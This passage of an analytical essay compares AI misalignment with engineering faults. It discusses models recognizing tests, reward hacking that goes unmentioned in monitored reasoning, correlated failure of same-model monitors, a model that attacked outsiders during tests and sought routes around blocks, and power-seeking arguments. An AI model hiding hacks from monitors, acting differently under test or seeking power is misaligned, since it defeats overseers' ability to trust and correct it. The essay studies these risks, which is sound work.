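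For many products, engineers may not need to explain a learned goal. The appliance company can take away the agent's power to close tickets whether the agent has a goal, a habit or a bad database. This is a strength of the method, and it means some misalignment is harmless in a well-designed system. The method helps less when a product is useful only because it has wide powers, as with an agent that repairs software on the open internet. Engineers then need to know which goals training is likely to produce and how to detect them, and they can't learn this from a table of possible causes.

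## Does misalignment break assumptions that hazard analysis relies on?

Misalignment could violate four assumptions that engineers usually make when they judge a hazard: that a faulty part won't work around the safeguards, that tests are a fair sample of use, that a fault is gone once its symptoms are, and that separate safeguards fail independently. Analysts can list a learned goal as a cause beside a dropped repair order or a faulty sensor, but they may not be able to treat it like those other causes. If no other design fault violates all four assumptions in the same way, that would be a strong reason to treat misalignment as a distinct risk.

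Some established methods assume even more, and Carlucci and colleagues rejected several of them before choosing STPA and two related methods. Fault trees trace an accident back to failures of individual parts, and they need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Hazard and operability studies assume that each step of a process has a well-defined design intent, and they aren't suited to analyzing adversaries. Carlucci and colleagues also found no sound way to quantify the risk of losing control of an AI system. Analysts can estimate the risk of cyberattacks using a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data, but for loss of control they have no such catalogue, no past catastrophes to count, and only immature tests of what models tend to do.

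### A fault that keeps its competence

Most faults make a machine worse at its job. A worn brake takes longer to stop the car, so the driver may notice in time. But a system that has learned the wrong goal can remain skilled, as in the game where an agent moved expertly around obstacles while following its partner from one penalty to the next.

Ordinary machines can also do the wrong thing competently. The subsystem that Boeing added to the 737 MAX relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed, the subsystem treated the nose as too high and pushed it down, as designed. It did so again after the pilots had brought the nose back up, working against their efforts to save the plane.

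But the subsystem could act only by moving part of the tail, and pilots could cut power to the motor that moved it. A general-purpose AI agent can act in many more ways. Suppose the appliance company's support agent has ten ways to get a ticket closed without solving the problem, and the company blocks nine of them without knowing which one the agent uses. If the agent only has a habit of using one way, there is a 90 percent chance that the company has blocked it. But if the agent has learned closing tickets as a goal and tries one way after another, the nine blocks only delay it until it tries the tenth.

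Security engineers are used to assuming that a burglar will search for the one open door, so locking nine doors out of ten does not make a house 90 percent safe. Here, unusually, a component of the company's own product does the searching. It is uncertain how far current models do this. In the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes looked for another route when researchers closed the first, but another model gave up readily when told that it could.

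### Tests that a system can recognize

If a product passes 300 tests without a failure, engineers can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time, because a product with a 1 percent failure rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing them all (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This reasoning assumes that the product behaves in tests as it does in use. If it doesn't, engineers learn very little about its failure rate in use, however many tests it passes.

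Volkswagen designed its emissions software to defeat this reasoning. Engineers had written code that recognized an emissions test, so there was code to find and there were people who knew about it. Researchers could also expose the difference simply by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road.

AI models can learn to recognize tests without being programmed to, which is called evaluation awareness. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined a part of o3's training that aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training. Although this training included no alignment tests, the share of responses to such tests in which the model's written reasoning showed that it recognized an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The share stayed at zero in capability tests. In both kinds of test, the model also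 reasoned more often about how a task might be graded or monitored, beyond what the task itself stated. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think such reasoning may be widely useful for earning reward, which would explain why training strengthens it.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability directly in *EvalDetectBench*. They gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) did better than its predecessors. These scores are probably an upper limit on how well models recognize tests unprompted, because Li and colleagues asked them outright. The real conversations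 came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic.

A model can distinguish tests from ordinary use without showing it in its responses. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models and found that the internal activity of each one distinguished test prompts from ordinary users' prompts. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses gave no sign that it had recognized a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention one. In the two models whose earlier versions could also be examined, the distinction was already present after pre-training, and fine-tuning sharpened it.

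Recognizing a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores, but alarming prompts might have caused both the remark and the refusal. The paper also cites experiments in which researchers changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being tested, which is better evidence of cause and effect.

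On the other side, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that a reasoning model acts much the same whether or not it remarks on being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that remarks about being tested were extremely rare in its own tests, although it describes unspoken awareness as likely. In one of the tests that OpenAI examined, o3 reasoned increasingly about oversight during training, but its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start.

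Recognizing a test can make a model behave better or worse, so evaluators can't correct a good score by subtracting a fixed amount. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Much as a car's exhaust can be measured on the road, researchers can test a model on a real conversation by removing the last reply and having the model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the conversation still contains traces of the model that originally took part, even when they replaced up to nine messages, and that these traces affect how much the conversation seems like a test. Developers can also monitor a model in actual use. But measuring a car's exhaust on the road doesn't make the car more harmful, whereas nobody should give a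 model a real chance to attack a hospital to see whether it does. For the most dangerous behavior, evaluators have to rely on simulations, which a model might recognize as tests.

Volkswagen's cars had already shown that a system can pass its tests and behave differently afterwards. Investigators could find this out by reading the company's code and emails or questioning its engineers. An AI model's developers may be entirely honest, in which case these methods would reveal nothing.

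### A repair that removes only the symptom

Suppose the appliance company's engineers read the support agent's notes and find one where it wrote that a ticket can be closed because the customer is unlikely to write back. They penalize such notes in further training, and the agent stops writing them. It may now be solving customers' problems, or it may be closing the same tickets without recording why.

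Google has reported a case like this. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. To estimate what happens when training also puts direct pressure on that reasoning, Google analyzed an existing small training run in which this had happened. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, measured by how often the model used words related to hacking. But signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

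The two increases compound. If the 26 percent increase applies to the number of hacks, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start of training there were 1,260 at the end. Silent hacks rose from 112 to about 459, roughly four times as many, while anyone counting suspicious words would have seen what looked like a large improvement.

The run did not contribute to any production model, and the model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end. But there is good evidence that the pressure on its reasoning caused the decline in mentions, because the rate stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning.

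Companies make the same mistake when managers punish people who report problems. They get fewer reports but just as many problems. Kroll and colleagues list cultures of "no bad news" among the preconditions of disaster. The usual advice is to protect the source of information and check it against something else. Checking worked for Google, which could count silent hacks because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning.

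A repair is harder to judge without a good second measure. In one of OpenAI's tests, which gave a model a reason to falsify records, o3 took the misaligned action 95.2 percent of the time late in its capabilities training and 0.7 percent of the time in the released version. The share of responses that included reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the intended reasons or not to write the other reasons down. A mechanic who doubts a brake repair can take off the wheel and look, but nobody can yet inspect a network's weights in the same way.

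A model's written reasoning can become a poor guide to misalignment even if nobody penalizes the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained three models on three tasks with rewards that conflicted with the intent of the request. As the models became more misaligned, their reasoning remained a poor way to detect it, because they discussed the prompt but not necessarily what was being rewarded. As a remedy, the paper has researchers analyze the training runs, describe what was actually rewarded, and use that description to train a model whose reasoning is easier to monitor. They don't need to know in advance what was wrong with the reward, but somebody has to suspect this kind of concealment before they can reduce it.

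### Copies that fail together

Engineers protect dangerous systems with several safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. Suppose the appliance company uses three to catch false promises, and each misses 1 case in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss the same case only 1 time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that affects all three at once. Reliability engineers write the shared fraction as β and each safeguard's miss rate as *p*. All three then miss a case with probability

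β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]³ = 0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001,

or about once in 1,000. The protection is a thousand times weaker, although each safeguard looks exactly as good as before when tested alone.

| Share of misses with a common cause | All three safeguards miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 case in 1,000,000 |
| 1 percent | About 1 in 9,900 |
| 10 percent | About 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would defeat it too. Reducing the fraction of failures that the safeguards share would help far more.

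A well-known example from ordinary software is the first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996. Its main guidance computer and its backup ran the same software. The same oversized number stopped both within a fraction of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. The backup would have helped if a loose wire had disabled the main computer, but it was useless against a mistake in the software they shared.

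An AI company can easily build the same weakness into its safeguards. One copy of a model might answer customers while a second reviews its messages and a third audits closed tickets. Because all three have the same weights, if training taught them to treat a thank-you message as proof of a solved problem, each will approve a ticket that should stay open. Carlucci and colleagues describe a slower version of the problem, in which reviewers judge each change to a company's software separately and nobody checks the combined effect.

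Copies don't share every failure, because a model's behavior also depends on its instructions and on what it has just been doing. In the 2026 incidents, fresh copies of Mythos 5 usually recognized evidence of real systems that the copy at work had almost never acknowledged. A second copy with a different job can therefore be a useful check. But monitors that read the first copy's reasoning would have accepted its mistaken conclusion, so safeguards that share information can fail together even when they are not copies. The one-tenth in the calculation is only an illustration. A company would have to measure the real fraction for its own safeguards on dangerous cases, because copies may agree more often on those than on easy questions.

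### The engineer's reply

Kroll and colleagues, who object to treating AI as "a completely novel or alien technology" for which safety has to be reinvented, would find little here surprising. They criticize organizations that multiply small failure probabilities together, often relying on the manufacturer's claims, and then ignore the risk because the result is tiny. They say that safety science has moved beyond models in which failures happen at random. They also say that other industries have already met hazards such as easily gamed standards and safety procedures carried out for their own sake. Security engineers could add that their field studies adaptive opponents.

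The reply is correct about each feature by itself. The 737 MAX subsystem kept working effectively while doing the wrong thing, Volkswagen's cars behaved differently under test, people hide bad news when they are punished for it, and Ariane 5's computers failed together. Misalignment may be worse in each case, but the difference is one of degree. An AI agent has more ways to act, nobody has to plan the deception, and engineers can't easily inspect the result.

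Several of these features have also occurred together before. A dishonest accountant is skilled, behaves well during audits, and may change methods when the firm introduces a new control. Firms respond with surprise audits and a rule that one person can't both approve and make a payment. That rule depends on the two people being independent, and a company gives up that independence when it fills both posts with copies of one model. The threat of prison can also deter an accountant, and colleagues who know something may report it. A company has no such help if training produced the fault and no human knows about it.

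That last feature comes closest to a difference in kind, but it has a parallel outside engineering. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without anyone planning it. A treatment can kill the vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply and pass on their resistance. To deal with this, doctors needed laboratory tests for resistance and different prescribing rules, but they did not need a new idea of safety.

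Misalignment differs from other design faults in degree, but by enough to change how engineers should work. Safety engineers normally assume that a system's parts won't adapt to defeat its safeguards, and they leave deliberate attacks to security engineers. That division isn't safe with a capable model, because a part the engineers built themselves may respond to safeguards as an attacker would. Engineers already know to test without warning, keep the measurements they use for checking separate from those they use for repairs, and avoid relying on identical backups. The methods for doing these things with a trained network are much less developed. For example, a firm can hold a surprise audit by not announcing the date, but evaluators don't yet have a reliable way to prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested.

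## Does the artifact view justify doubt about existential risk?

An AI system that works around its safeguards could do serious damage, but companies and countries can recover from most damage. Some researchers fear that misaligned AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects, which they call an existential risk. Several leading defenders of the artifact view think this fear is exaggerated or misdirected. Some of their arguments are good, but those don't depend on the claim that people made the system.

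### Why almost any goal could favor power

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the classic argument for existential risk to a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess if somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on, whether or not it hates people.

Omohundro (2013) also argues, in *Rational agents have universal drives*, that a chess robot has a reason to kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. It has a reason to resist anyone who wants it to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. More computing power and money would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid theft or murder. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects a system to act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

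Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divides the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and keeping one's goals, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent that might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

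The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a longer argument on this basis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out as six claims about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
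4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost its power entirely.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimates the probability of each claim given that the earlier ones are true. If each of the six had an 80 percent chance, the chance that all were true would be about 26 percent (0.8⁶). Critics can therefore lower the estimate a good deal without refuting any single claim, though even a much smaller figure would be alarming.

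### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some critics said the argument projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) answered mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In a simplified version of their setting, an agent can switch off forever, or stay on and settle in room A or room B. We don't know which outcome its reward function favors, so we consider all six ways of assigning rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three outcomes. Switching off earns the most in two of them, and staying on earns the most in the other four. With 999 rooms instead of two, switching off would earn the most in only one of every 1,000 possible assignments.

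Their theorems generalize this. Roughly, if the options one action leaves open include a copy of those another leaves open, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the first action as favor the second. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while other moves leave thousands of outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, whether or not they have anything to do with the game's score.

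Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the total reward the best policy can collect starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect, and γ sets how much future rewards count. E is an average over possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. An agent that can stay in either of two rooms has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

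These results concern perfectly optimal agents in small, fully specified worlds. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended them to many other ways of making decisions. But Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. They also note that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so the choice isn't random in practice.

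Turner later criticized this kind of reasoning in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), which calls the two papers "irrelevant counting arguments". The essay borrows an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers. Almost none of the functions that fit the sums in its training data get new sums right, yet training produces a network that can add. The number of bad possibilities is therefore a poor guide to what training will produce.

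That objection is sound, but the essay's optimism is less convincing now than when it was written. According to the essay, nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. The 2026 experiments on o3 come close to a counterexample, because the model's honesty late in training depended on what its grader rewarded. The essay also excludes systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously, and such training is now common.

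### From useful power to catastrophic power

Thorstad thinks the argument for existential risk conflates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents are likely to pursue it, and that many agents are likely to pursue it so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also value fairness and other people's welfare. An AI with several goals might likewise want some power without pursuing it to the point of catastrophe.

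Adding the premise that the AI is misaligned isn't enough to show that it would be catastrophic. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To be catastrophic, a misaligned system would have to give far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or value something else so much that it outweighs that loss.

Thorstad challenges the theorems by replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there, so engineers could remove the threat by offering agents a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see all those states as much the same as being off, then the number of states is little help in predicting what the agent will do, and the original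 argument about shutdown depended on counting them. Thorstad adds that there are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the street, but this doesn't make an ordinary person likely to choose one.

Other philosophers also make weaker claims for instrumental convergence than Bostrom did. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) reports Gallow's finding that, without assumptions about an AI's designers, only a few aims are convergent, such as preserving options and leaving less to chance. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the claim about power has "at least an element of truth" but may be of limited use for prediction.

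Thorstad's evidence about real models is weaker. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. The model said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. But in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, Claude Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that its attack would harm a real person, and it still continued the attack when it could. A model's answers to moral questions are therefore poor evidence of how it will act.

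Thorstad shows that the leading arguments don't establish a catastrophe, but he doesn't show that one is unlikely. His case also doesn't rely on the artifact view. He allows that AI systems may be agents with goals and asks how far they would go to achieve them, so someone who holds the agent view can accept every objection.

### Johnson and Verdicchio on the chess robot

In *AI Anxiety* (2017), Johnson and Verdicchio make three charges that come from viewing AI as an artifact. The most general is sociotechnical blindness, the failure to see the people around AI. They compare stories of an AI takeover to imagining a stock exchange where bots keep trading even though nobody wants to make money and no companies back the shares.

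Johnson and Verdicchio also think people confuse two kinds of autonomy. Human autonomy is the capacity to choose and act, which we associate with freedom, whereas a computer's autonomy may mean only that its programmers can't predict its exact output. People who hear that a machine is autonomous may picture something with free will and interests of its own. Finally, they accuse futurists of jumping to an endpoint without considering the steps that lead there, each of which involves human decisions about what to fund, build and use.

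They see the confusion about autonomy in Omohundro's example of a chess robot. They argue that he uses words like "drive" and "self-protection" as metaphors, then treats the robot as though it had these traits in the human sense. They ask, "Who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" To stab someone, they say, a robot would need a hand, software to control it, and sensors that could locate the victim.

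Johnson and Verdicchio's complaint about language doesn't apply to Bostrom's version of the argument. Bostrom had already objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would get them into trouble and interfere with other things they want. Likewise, the argument requires only a system that compares plans by how well they serve a goal. Johnson and Verdicchio's objection about chess is stronger. Deep Blue evaluated only chess moves, so stopping a roboticist from shutting it down was not among its options. The argument applies only to systems that can represent their own shutdown and do something about it.

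The question about the knife was a good one in 2017. Today, companies routinely give AI agents a web browser, an email account and the ability to run programs, because an agent without them is much less useful. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders through internet access that it had for downloading tools. As Johnson and Verdicchio would insist, people gave it that access, but they did so for an ordinary reason and didn't expect an attack.

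The charge that believers in existential risk ignore human decisions is also too broad. Two of Carlsmith's six claims concern what people will have reason to build and be tempted to deploy. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's review of the power-seeking argument (2024, *Artificial Intelligence*) also discusses why people might deploy such systems despite the danger. AI depends on people to run power stations and chip factories, but this limits how long a takeover could last more than how much harm it could do, because a system could wipe out humanity before breaking down for lack of repairs.

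Johnson and Verdicchio accept that AI can be dangerous. They write that "inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control", and that switching AI off will have worse consequences the more people have come to depend on it. They want the public to direct its anxiety at the people who make decisions about AI, which is compatible with a high estimate of the risk.

### What made things can do

Bryson and Kime argue that the threats AI poses are "not qualitatively different" from those of other artifacts, including factories, advertising, weapons and political systems. They write that computers magnify human mistakes, but so do levers, pulleys and organized government. In their view, fears of ambitious machines distract people from the real danger of misuse.

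Bryson and Kime may be right that AI brings no new kind of danger, but their list includes weapons, and those can already be catastrophic. Nuclear weapons have no goals, and people design, build and launch them, yet a large nuclear war could kill much of humanity. Bryson and Kime write that an internet worm no more intends to out-compete other programs "than a bomb intends to destroy a city", but a bomb can destroy a city without intending to, so a thing's lack of intentions doesn't limit how much harm it can do.

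A defender of the artifact view who thinks existential risk is low needs further premises, usually that people will stay in control of AI, that they will adopt it gradually enough to correct mistakes, and that its abilities will remain limited. None of these premises follows from the fact that people make AI.

### Trust that a system has to earn

Narayanan and Kapoor defend versions of all three premises in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their most direct argument is about the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. They argue that nobody would give a system such power until it had worked reliably in less important settings. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled a factory.

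"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but might find out through research. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Uncertainty about nuclear war is different because it comes mostly from how unpredictable events are.

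Critics reply that AI is more like nuclear war, since the risk depends on countless future decisions about how to build and use it. AI risk seems to combine both kinds of uncertainty. Research can help establish whether training tends to produce power-seeking goals, but it can't settle whether companies will release such systems anyway. A speculative risk also needn't be small, and even a 2 percent chance of an asteroid impact was well worth investigating.

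The events of 2026 partly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Tests exposed Mythos 5's misconduct, and later models from the same company attacked outsiders less often. But the attacks took place during the tests, so the model reached real people and companies before it had earned anyone's trust. Anthropic's audits had also failed to warn of misconduct this severe. And a system that can recognize a test might behave better during it and be trusted when it shouldn't be.

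### Control, adoption and ability in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that supervising AI will make up a growing share of human work, partly because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They list many methods of control that don't require a person to approve every action, such as automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. But they offer "normal technology" as both a prediction and a recommendation, and recommending that people keep control is not evidence that they will. Even the UK AI Security Institute, which specializes in testing dangerous models, ran its hacking exercises without live monitoring. Anthropic has since added live monitors to its own tests, so better control is possible, but organizations have to choose to pay for it.

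Competition could make that choice harder. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this worry by comparing civilian AI to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but they didn't race to cut safety at power stations, because the effects of an accident fall mostly on the country that has it. The comparison works for an AI system that runs one factory, but much less well for an AI agent on the open internet, which can do harm anywhere. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, where competition between countries is likely to be strongest.

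Their evidence for slow adoption is better. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners first had to rearrange them around production lines. In medicine and other regulated fields, safety rules slow adoption further. But adoption has been fast at the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code and a misaligned model would have an unusually good opportunity to influence its successors. Slow average adoption across the economy gives little protection if the most dangerous use is among the earliest.

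The premise of limited ability has held up worst. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Floridi (2016) called true AI "utterly implausible". Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing but think that people who use AI will keep pace with AI alone. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events like elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Models have since overtaken typical members of the public at forecasting and are approaching the best human forecasters. In experiments, they have also been more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates. Those debates don't test the prediction about self-interest, however, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate.

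Mathematics is a clearer test of ability. Turner and colleagues recall that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an AI turning the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in another field, discrete geometry. This counts against the idea that AI's abilities will stay modest. It also shows that a system can do extremely difficult work without seizing resources. However, a proof is a task with a clear end, and an agent with lasting goals and broad powers might behave differently.

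### Four combinations of views

Because the level of risk depends on these further premises, a person can combine either view of AI with either level of concern.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini regard systems built on language models as agents, but argued in 2023 that such agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. According to Thorstad's summary, they reason that these models understand morality well enough to be much less prone to exploit a badly stated goal. By contrast, the AI researcher Stella Biderman expects somebody to deliberately create an AI to take over the world. In an answer that Turner quotes, Biderman says this requires "zero claims about agency or malice" on the AI's part.

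| | Higher existential risk | Lower existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Artifact view** | Biderman: somebody will build an AI for the purpose of taking over | Bryson and Kime: fears of world conquest by machines are exaggerated, and the real danger is misuse |
| **Agent view** | Yudkowsky and Soares: training produces drives that nobody chose, and a superhuman system that had them would kill everyone | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini: agents built on language models understand what people mean |

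These placements are approximate. Biderman's answer fits the artifact view but doesn't commit her to it, and it concerns misuse, so it doesn't support treating misalignment as a distinct risk. Johnson and Verdicchio are hard to place in either column because they reject the usual takeover stories but accept that people could lose control.

### Catastrophe without one powerful agent

The engineer Eric Drexler offered a more specific reason for optimism in 2019. He proposed that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services, each with a limited task such as translating a document or designing a chip, instead of a single agent with long-term goals. A service that finishes its work in an hour has little reason to resist being switched off afterwards. This argument suits the artifact view well because it relies on what makers choose to build. But companies are also building agents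 that work for long periods with broad permissions, because customers want them. Turner's own list of dangers includes people using extra software to turn models into agents and assigning them large-scale projects.

Humanity could also lose control even if every AI system remained a well-behaved tool. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive existential risk, in which an AI openly takes over, and accumulative risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society's institutions. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument about "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. Governments and companies have had to pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of that work, people could slowly lose their influence.

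Narayanan and Kapoor take slow harms of this kind very seriously, including the concentration of power and the decline of the free press, but they think such harms are unlikely to be existential. They may be right, but the artifact view doesn't support their judgment, because people make every important decision in this scenario. One company that hands its complaint handling to an AI agent can take the work back. If every company and government department has done the same and dismissed the staff who knew how to do the work, each can still switch its system off, but hardly any can manage without it.

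## Is the dispute between the artifact view and the agent view only about words?

The artifact view and the agent view may be less opposed than they look, because people who hold them can expect the same future from AI. An engineer and an alignment researcher could agree about everything the appliance company's support agent has done and will do, and still argue about whether it is an agent. If they disagree about nothing else, their dispute is verbal, meaning that it exists only because they use the word "agent" differently.

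The philosopher William James gave a famous example of a dispute that is only about words. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them, and people disagree about whether he goes around the squirrel. He does if "going around" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people notice both meanings, they have nothing left to disagree about.

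### Banning the contested word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a test for less obvious cases, the method of elimination. The parties stop using the contested word and try to state something they still disagree about. If they can, the dispute is at least partly about the world; if they can't, it is probably verbal. For example, people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he used the knife, but people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree about its size, its orbit and everything else.

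The leftover disagreement must also be part of the original one, which roughly means that settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question. Chalmers does not regard the test as mechanical. It can fail if a language has no other words for the subject. Its result also applies to a particular pair of people, because the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair and a real one between another.

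Chalmers lists "What is action?" among the questions that are especially likely to produce verbal disputes. The artifact view is a claim about whose actions an AI's outputs are, so its dispute with the agent view may be verbal too. But *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof, since philosophers usually choose their words with care. We can find out whether this dispute is merely verbal only by applying the test.

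### The support agent without the contested words

Suppose the engineer and the researcher are not allowed to use the words "agent", "goal", "action" or "design error", or close substitutes like "wants" and "pursues". They call the support agent "the ticket software".

The engineer, who holds the artifact view, can still say: "The company built the ticket software, rewarded closed tickets and let the software write to customers. Only the company and its staff should answer for the false assurances. They can find out what they got wrong and correct it."

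The researcher, who holds the agent view, can say, "Training has produced ticket software whose outputs lead to closed tickets in many circumstances. If the company blocks one way of closing tickets, the outputs will change and tickets will close in another way. This may continue after the company corrects the reward."

Neither Johnson nor the researcher has mentioned whether the software "really" acts. To check whether that question is gone or just unstated, Chalmers suggests replacing the banned word "action" with two new ones, one for each meaning. *Action₁* could be behavior that comes from an intending to act, which Johnson traces to human freedom. *Action₂* could be behavior that a system's internal states select because of its likely results. The researcher never claimed the software was capable of action₁. Johnson's argument doesn't exclude action₂, since she accepts that a computer's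 internal states can cause events that help or harm people, so the two no longer disagree about what the software is like.

Johnson and Verdicchio come close to conceding that the dispute is only about words. They write that before a machine's behavior could count as "kind", "malicious" or "self-preserving", people would have to agree to use those words for computers.

Other pairs of people would have a real dispute. Someone who thought the software had free will would disagree with Johnson about action₁. If the company's lawyer refused to compensate a customer because "the software did it", the lawyer and the customer would be arguing about money and fairness, and banning words wouldn't end the argument. But the agent view doesn't support the lawyer, because it allows makers to be held fully responsible.

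"Design error" also has a wide and a narrow sense. The engineer and the researcher agree about the wide sense but may still disagree about the narrow one, because whether competent makers could have avoided the problem is a question of fact.

Three more disagreements survive the ban, and the company could investigate each of them.

| Question | What the company could try | Result that suggests a learned goal | Result that suggests a simpler fault |
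|---|---|---|---|
| How does the behavior carry over to new situations? | Move the software, without retraining, to the returns department, where cases end with "archive" instead of "close" | It archives returns that nobody has dealt with | It sends its usual message and tries a command that no longer exists |
| Does the behavior adjust when safeguards change? | Tell the software that only customers can now close tickets | It starts pressing customers to close them | It carries on as before, and the tickets stay open |
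| Is it enough to correct the makers' mistake? | Retrain the software with a reward for working appliances, checked by announced phone calls, then phone other customers without warning | It solves the problems that staff had said they would check, and neglects the rest | It solves both kinds equally often |

The experiment with the new safeguard works only if the company doesn't retrain the software between the change and the test. Otherwise the new behavior might come from further training rather than the software's own adjustment.

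The answer to the last question seems to vary among real systems. More varied training largely corrected the CoinRun agent, but ordinary safety training only partly corrected the Anthropic model that had learned to cheat.

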